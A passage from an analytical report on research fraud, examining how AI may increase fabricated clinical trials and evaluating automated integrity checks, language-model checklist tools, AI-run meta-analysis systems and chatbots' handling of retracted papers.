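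AI also makes it less effective to request raw data, until now the best way to expose false trials. Carlisle found far more false data when he had a trial's spreadsheet, partly because believable patient records were hard to invent. In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2025), Lumbard and Routledge still call open data a frontline defence against fraud. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* (2025) warns that fraudsters could share an invented dataset alongside a paper to make it more convincing. Journals should keep asking for data, because many fabricators will still make mistakes, but a clean spreadsheet is now weaker evidence that the patients existed.

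### What happens if false trials double

Even if language models never help anyone get past INSPECT-SR, a larger number of false trials would cause trouble. If *F* false trials arrive in a year and reviewers catch a proportion *d* of them, the number that get through is

$$F \times (1-d)$$

Suppose that reviewers receive 50 fabricated trials a year and catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. If the number of fabricated trials doubles to 100 and the detection rate stays the same, 40 get through. To keep that number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the fabricated trials, and 90% after another doubling.

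The reviewers' work also grows. INSPECT-SR takes a median of 45 minutes, so two reviewers together spend an hour and a half on each trial, or 1,500 hours on the first 1,000 trials. The table assumes that these hours never increase and that the number of genuine trials stays at 950.

| False trials per year | Hours needed | Trials left unscreened each year | False trials admitted if all are eventually screened | False trials admitted if the unscreened go in unchecked |
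|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,575 | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| 200 | 1,725 | 150 | 80 | 96 |
| 400 | 2,025 | 350 | 160 | 222 |
| 800 | 2,625 | 750 | 320 | 526 |

The first doubling of fabricated trials adds 5% to the work, because most trials are still genuine. After four doublings, reviewers would leave 750 trials a year unscreened. Honest investigators would bear most of the delay, since they ran more than half of the trials in the queue. Review teams with a deadline would be tempted to include unscreened trials, and the last column shows the effect of including them.

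At the rate Richardson reports for paper mills, four doublings would take six years. Nobody has shown that false trials are increasing that fast, and reviewers could find more time or better methods. But journals have already had a similar problem with submissions. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that formulaic NHANES manuscripts were overwhelming some journals. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, says this happens because producing another fraudulent paper takes almost no effort, while reviewing one takes as much as before.

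### Why cheaper writing may not mean more fraud

Sceptics can reply that the work of writing papers never held fraud back. Fujii published well over 100 fabricated trials without a language model. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025) counts more than 1,000 agencies that sell academic papers or support, many for high fees. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), an editor-in-chief's account, paper mills used to employ people with doctorates to write their articles and now also use AI. It also says that customers pay more to be listed as an author on an article that a journal has already accepted. This suggests that they are paying largely for acceptance, which AI does not provide.

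Richardson's evidence fits this view. Some editors at PLOS One and Hindawi journals handled problematic articles far more often than chance would explain. One Indian broker advertised a list of journals in which it guaranteed publication, and when a major index dropped a journal, the broker quickly replaced it. A mill with access to such journals could sell even badly written papers before 2022. Better prose does little for a mill that lacks this access. The number of customers depends on how many doctors and scientists need publications for a job or promotion. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* reports that Richardson's co-authors therefore call for changes to research incentives.

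Journals can also refuse a type of paper once they notice a problem with it. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering papers that use only NHANES data. So far, few paper-mill articles seem to have reached systematic reviews. *Beyond genuine collaboration*, an article on strategic co-authorship, cites an estimate that about 0.15% of reviews from 2013 to 2024 cited a retracted paper-mill article. The share that cited any paper-mill article is higher, because journals never retract most of these articles.

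The sceptics are probably right that AI alone will not multiply the number of false trials as fast as it has cut the cost of writing them. But they overlook that demand can rise when prices fall, since a doctor who could not afford a paper mill can now use a chatbot. They also overlook that journals cannot respond to false trials as they did to NHANES papers, because a publisher can refuse papers that rely on one survey but cannot refuse all randomised trials.

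Their argument also addresses only how many people fabricate trials, not how well they hide it. Someone seeking a promotion might have invented a trial in 2019 by copying blocks of patients, and can now submit data with fewer signs of fabrication. If that cut the detection rate in the example from 60% to 30%, 35 of the 50 false trials would go undetected instead of 20, with no increase in fraud.

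## Automated checks and AI-run reviews, 2024 to 2026

If the number of fabricated trials grows and reviewers have no more time to check them, software will have to do some of the screening. Programs already look up retractions, recalculate published statistics and search for copied images, and researchers have tested language models on the checklists that reviewers use. Language models can also run a whole review, from the search to the pooled effect, which creates another way for fabricated trials to enter the evidence.

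### Retraction alerts

The simplest automated check compares a reviewer's references with the Retraction Watch database. Zotero and EndNote, two reference managers, do this automatically. According to *Resource Review*, an assessment of EndNote 21, the program detects a retracted paper within minutes of import, lists it in a separate folder and warns anyone who tries to cite it. It also rescans the library whenever the user opens it, so it can catch a trial that a journal retracts during a review.

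*Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that either program would have identified every retracted article in its sample. But both rely on the Retraction Watch database and will miss any retraction it lacks. A user in *Retracted articles*, a thread on Zotero's forum, suspects that the database lacks some papers that Crossref, the main registry of article identifiers, marks as retracted.

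Reviewers usually export their references to screening software such as Covidence or Rayyan, and retraction warnings can also get lost in that transfer. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that the makers of reference managers ensure the retraction label is exported with the reference. University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Tips to filter out retracted articles from systematic reviews* describes a routine that still takes several steps and three programs.

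Cochrane matched retractions against its published reviews and found retracted papers in the analyses of just under 1% of about 9,500 reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews*. Cochrane also plans to alert review authors automatically when a journal retracts a trial they included.

Human follow-up was much slower than the automated check in one of the two reviews used to test the procedure, a Cochrane review of antioxidants for reduced fertility. In December 2023 the Feet of Clay Detector, a program that searches reference lists for retracted papers, flagged four in the review. Cochrane added a note a year later. By March 2026 journals had retracted seven of the review's studies and issued expressions of concern about two more, and the authors still had to remove all nine in their next update.

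Automatically emailing authors who have cited a retracted article seems to do little to reduce further citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. For one group, their program RetractoBot emailed the authors who had cited the articles, delivering 246,749 messages in early 2024. Over a year of follow-up, the two groups gathered new citations at practically the same rate, even though 81% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question had not known about the retractions. One likely reason is that most new citations come from people who have not cited the article before, and RetractoBot did not email them.

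None of these alerts can help until a journal acts, and journals have left many suspect trials unretracted for years.

### Checks on numbers, images and registrations

Software can also run the statistical tests on many trials at once. The bayesma package for the statistics program R automates four of INSPECT-SR's 21 checks: baseline p-values, participant numbers, GRIM and the recalculation of reported p-values. Users must first enter each trial's figures in a table, and they answer the other 17 questions themselves. The package's guide uses eight simulated trials, so it shows how the checks behave but not how often they are right.

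Two of the simulated trials show why a person should check the output. In the first, investigators assigned 150 patients to each group, but the patients analysed and those lost to follow-up total only 147 in one group and 146 in the other. The package rates this as a serious concern, so the guide's suggested main analysis excludes the trial. A reviewer using INSPECT-SR by hand might first ask whether the seven missing patients had withdrawn before treatment.

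The second trial fails GRIM partly because it reports a mean pain score of 4.75 for 90 patients. That mean is impossible if the scores are whole numbers but possible if the investigators recorded pain to a tenth of a point, as they often do. The user has to tell the program which kind of score the trial used, and someone who processes hundreds of trials in bulk will probably get this wrong quite often.

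Image-screening programs such as ImageTwin and Proofig look for copied, flipped, rotated or spliced figures. Mo and colleagues cite a manual search of more than 20,000 biomedical papers that found inappropriately duplicated images in about 4% of them. At least half of those cases looked deliberate. Mo and colleagues say the programs miss invented numbers and new AI-generated images. The programs are therefore most useful for laboratory research, where the evidence is often a photograph, whereas a trial report that compares deaths in two groups may have no image to screen.

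Comparing a paper with its registration can reveal that investigators changed the main outcome, the sample size or the dates. Mo and colleagues write that people still do this mostly by hand and that automating it is a major missed opportunity. They describe the COMPare project, which checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. The share of planned primary outcomes reported ranged from 25% to 96%, and the reports added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

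Those figures also suggest that such a program would be hard to use against fabrication. If it flagged every mismatch, it would flag a large proportion of the trials in the best journals, most of which presumably took place, and a fabricator could avoid being flagged by writing the paper to match the registration. Checking whether the investigators registered the trial before enrolling patients would be more useful, because a program can compare two dates reliably.

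### Language models that answer checklist questions

Many of the remaining checks require someone to read the report. Researchers have tested language models on two similar tasks: checking reports against the CONSORT reporting checklist and assessing risk of bias with the RoB 2 tool.

In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (2025), Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues asked language models whether each of 50 trial reports contained each CONSORT item. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini 81%. The team then ran GPT-4o mini on 21,041 reports. Four human reviewers checked its answers on 70 of those reports and found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. The team dropped four items that the model handled badly, and acknowledges that this probably overstates its accuracy.

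*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the harder task of classifying 37 items in each of 150 trials as adequately reported, inadequately reported or not applicable. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.887 on adequately reported items, but the best score on inadequately reported items was 0.385, by GPT-5 mini.

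Overall accuracy hides this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 80.6% of items correctly, but always answering "adequately reported" would have scored 70%, because experts had judged 70% of items that way. The models often treated missing information as "not applicable". They also took a description of how investigators generated the random sequence as proof that the sequence was concealed from the staff enrolling patients. The models did worst at noticing what is missing or does not fit, which assessing trustworthiness requires.

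*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RoB 2 assessments of 40 trials with those of Cochrane's reviewers, in tests that ended in August 2024. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial, and people took 31.5. In the 20 trials where reviewers were interested in the effect of being assigned a treatment, the model's overall judgement matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time, averaged over two runs. In the 20 where they were interested in the effect of actually following the treatment, it matched 70% of the time. A program that always answered "high" would have matched at least 90% of the time in this second group, because Cochrane had rated at least 18 of the 20 trials at high risk.

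The model's agreement on the second set rose from 70% to 90% when it answered only the detailed questions and RoB 2's own algorithm turned the answers into a judgement. Some of its remaining errors came from misreading how many patients had started and finished the trial. The results suggest letting the language model find the numbers and having ordinary software do the arithmetic.

Simply asking a model to find mistakes works much less well. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether thousands of published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall looked at the alleged errors in 30 articles and found only two plausible cases. The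 others were wrong or trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But a higher score on CONSORT or RoB 2 would not by itself mean that a model can detect fabrication, because both tools rely on the report being truthful.

INSPECT-AI is meant to address this directly. Bero's slides list it as future work and describe it as an AI version of parts of INSPECT-SR. The same list includes a searchable archive of completed INSPECT-SR investigations. Developers could use such an archive to test INSPECT-AI by comparing its answers with those of human assessors on the same trials. Agreement with the assessors would still be an imperfect standard, because nobody has measured how accurate their assessments are.

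### Sorting trials for human judgement

Mo and colleagues propose combining these checks in layers, with the cheap ones deciding which trials people examine first.

| Layer | What the checks look for | When they run | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Odd text, copied images, impossible statistics | While reviewers screen the search results | The software flags the trial for a closer look |
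| Trial | Mismatches with the registration, ethics or reporting problems, implausible baseline data | When reviewers read the full text, before they extract data | Reviewers apply INSPECT-SR to flagged trials first |
| Network | Records of the authors, institutions and journals | Across all candidate trials | A risk score sets the order of human review |
| Decision | Everything found so far | Before the analysis | People include or exclude the trial, investigate further, or correct earlier reviews |

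Mo and colleagues know of no widely used system that does all this. They consider CluePoints the closest. It is a commercial system that compares data between a trial's hospitals and looks for one that stands out. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with the company to develop such methods. The system monitors trials in progress, so it does not help reviewers with published reports, and it cannot make this comparison for a trial run at only one hospital.

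The usefulness of the sorting depends heavily on how many trials are false. In an invented example, a checker flags 80% of false trials and 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 trials.

| | 5% of trials false | 30% of trials false |
|---|---|---|
| False trials | 50 | 300 |
| False trials flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Sound trials flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 310 |
| Share of flagged trials that are false | 30% | 77% |
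| False trials missed | 10 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged trials that are false | 1.2% | 8.7% |

If 5% of trials are false, seven out of ten flags are mistaken, so excluding every flagged trial would remove more than twice as many sound trials as false ones. People therefore have to judge which flagged trials are sound. If 30% are false, the same checker's flags are mostly right, but nearly one in eleven of the trials that pass is false, so people can no longer rely on the unflagged trials without judging them themselves.

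Sorting still saves a lot of work. If two reviewers together spend an hour and a half on each trial, as with INSPECT-SR, they need 1,500 hours for all 1,000 trials but only about 200 for the 135 flagged ones. If they again recognise 60% of the false trials they examine, whether or not the software has flagged them, 20 of the 50 get through when they read everything and 26 when they read only the flagged trials. Missing six more false trials is a drawback, but many review teams would otherwise not screen at all.

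The saving matters most when reviewers have more trials than they can screen. In the previous section's example of 800 false and 950 genuine trials a year, 526 false trials got through when reviews included the unscreened ones. This checker would flag 735 trials, which reviewers could read in about 1,100 of their 1,500 hours. The number of false trials getting through would fall to 416, which is still more than half of them.

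### Adaptation, unfair flags and cost

Mo and colleagues warn that fabricators will learn to pass any check that becomes routine. This has already started with human checks. Bero's slides quote someone in publishing who noticed that authors used editors' questions to work out which problems the journal looked for, then fixed them in their next submissions.

In the example with 30% false trials, suppose fabricators adapt until the checker catches only 40% of their work. It then flags 190 trials instead of 310 and misses 180 false ones instead of 60. Anyone who watched only the number of flags would think fraud was falling. Regular tests on trials known to be false would reveal the drop in the checker's detection rate. Mo and colleagues want such systems to document their error rates.

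Flags based on an author's or institution's record are the most likely to be unfair. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an analysis of 775,000 articles that had cited retracted papers. Journals had retracted 1.43% of these articles, 12 times the global rate, and 9.58% of those that cited five retracted papers. Such citations are useful for deciding what to read first, but even among articles that cited five retracted papers, more than 90% had not been retracted. The link may also be partly due to timing, because journals often retract papers in batches and papers in the same journal tend to cite each other.

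Some developers train language models to recognise papers at risk of retraction. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), for example, screens biomedical articles. A model trained on past retractions may learn which papers attract investigation as well as which are false. If whistleblowers have concentrated on certain countries or specialties, the model's flags will be concentrated there too. *Pub-Guard-LLM* notes that earlier work paid little attention to bias.

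An average error rate can hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose half of the 950 sound trials in the example come from institutions with a poor record, and the checker wrongly flags 15% of those trials and 5% of the rest. The overall rate is still 10%, but investigators at the institutions with a poor record receive three quarters of the false flags.

The third warning is that many reviewers in poorer countries cannot afford the licences, computing and expertise that screening requires. Mo and colleagues point out that integrity rankings already penalise institutions in those countries most, and they want screening to be a shared public service. Otherwise, a hospital in a poor country might be unable to check its own investigators' trials before a foreign reviewer flags them using software.

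### How AI-run reviews work

Other developers use language models to write the review itself. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that divides a meta-analysis among about a dozen components, most of them language models with their own instructions.

The user types a research question. A planning model turns it into a protocol with eligibility criteria and search terms, and a search model queries PubMed, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and two preprint servers. Other components download the papers and select those that meet the criteria. An extraction model first maps each paper's experiments and outcomes, then copies the relevant statistics. A validation model looks for each number in the paper and removes any it cannot find. Ordinary code converts the results to a common scale and pools them with a random-effects model, and a final model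 writes the report.

Searching real databases avoids a well-known weakness of chatbots, which is that they often give faulty references. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, asked five free chatbots for 2,000 references related to articles in leading medical journals. They found that 47.8% of the references failed every identifier, link and relevance check.

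The main test of AutoSynthesis used a question from outside medicine, whether messages written by language models persuade people better than those written by humans. A complete run with GPT-5.4 mini took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. Human-run systematic reviews often take more than a thousand hours.

| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect estimates | 12 | 20 |
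| Pooled effect (standard deviations) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23) |

AutoSynthesis found a significant effect and the human review did not, a difference that could change a guideline panel's advice about a drug. Even so, Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by an amount within 0.20, a tolerance other researchers have used.

Part of the difference may come from counting the same experiments twice. Two of the included papers, both by Bai, have very similar titles. Both report three experiments, on a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and several other policies, with the same language models in the same order. They look like the preprint and journal version of one study, and together they supply six of the 20 estimates. AutoSynthesis removes duplicates by comparing titles, so a small change of title would be enough for the same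 data to be included twice. Reviewers using INSPECT-SR are asked to compare publications about the same trial, which should expose the duplication.

AutoSynthesis assesses risk of bias with RoB 2 or a similar tool, but its published methods and instructions include no search for retractions and no trustworthiness assessment. The planning model is instructed to lean heavily towards inclusion and not to set strict requirements for design, sample size or journal quality. The validation model protects against numbers made up by the extraction model, but not against numbers made up by the trial's authors, because those do appear in the paper.

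*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system that only extracts data. It links every value to a page of the trial report and sends a value to a person when two of its models give different results. In tests on prostate cancer trials, it was 91.7% accurate by itself. Accuracy would rise to 95.2% if a person corrected every error in the 15.6% of values it sent for review. These checks test whether the data were extracted correctly, but the paper does not describe any check on whether the trial is genuine.

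### Whether chatbots notice retractions

Many doctors and researchers will ask a chatbot about the literature. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether a journal had retracted the paper, and why.

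| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in a topic overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools, which their makers sell specifically for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may search their own copies of the literature, which fall behind when journals retract papers. The scoring was strict and counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. But ten of the papers were the most cited retracted articles on Retraction Watch's list, so a tool would probably do worse with an obscure trial.

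Models without internet access do even worse. Thelwall gave three of them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention online. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Even when they were right, they usually invented the reason. They rarely described an article as retracted when it wasn't, doing so in about one in 900 answers when they read full articles, but some of these false claims included a detailed, fictitious retraction notice. Hospitals may prefer offline models, as EviSearch uses, because documents stay on site, but they would need to give the model an up-to-date list of retractions.

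*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test in which three chatbots answered 93 questions, each on the subject of a different retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted article, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek's count may be low because it did not find the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions. ChatGPT, which had the highest count, was also the best of the three at identifying the article behind each question.

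This problem should be easier to fix than fabrication, because the retraction is already on record. Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, says its AI research assistant leaves retracted papers out of its answers. AutoSynthesis could do the same with little extra work, since it already queries Crossref, which distributes the Retraction Watch data.

### Faster corrections and faster spread

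The best argument for automation is that software could recheck every affected review on the day a journal retracts a trial. Xu and colleagues needed 60 volunteers to copy the numbers behind 4,095 meta-analyses. If software had extracted and stored those numbers when the reviews were published, recalculating the meta-analyses without a retracted trial would take minutes. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider updating existing, well-made meta-analyses a particularly promising use of their system.

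AI extraction may already be accurate enough for this, with some human help. If AI extracts each of a two-group trial's four numbers correctly 91.7% of the time and errors are independent, it will get all four right for about 71% of trials. At EviSearch's accuracy after review, that rises to about 82%. People are not clearly more accurate. Ahuja and colleagues cite an audit of published meta-analyses in which checkers could not reproduce the data for 17% of trials.

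After the recalculation, a program can show that a confidence interval now includes no effect, but an editor still has to decide whether the conclusion stands and what to do with the review. When Cochrane developed its procedure, some of those consulted thought that a review should be retracted if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and some would rarely retract a review for this reason.

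The same speed helps a false trial spread. Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint was online for eight months before the server withdrew it, and a handful of teams included it in meta-analyses during that time. At half an hour and $1.50 per review, thousands of people could have done the same, including many who would never have published the result or heard about the withdrawal. Cochrane can trace the trials in its own reviews, but nobody could trace those in reviews that exist only as a file on a doctor's computer or an answer in a chat window.

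An AI-run review can include a false trial on the day it appears, whereas automatic rechecking begins only after a retraction, which can take years or never come. As long as systems like AutoSynthesis pool trials without assessing their credibility, they will probably spread more false results than automatic rechecking removes. A few simple checks before pooling would considerably reduce this spread. Elgazzar's team registered its trial only after posting the results, so a program that compared the two dates could have excluded it from the first day.
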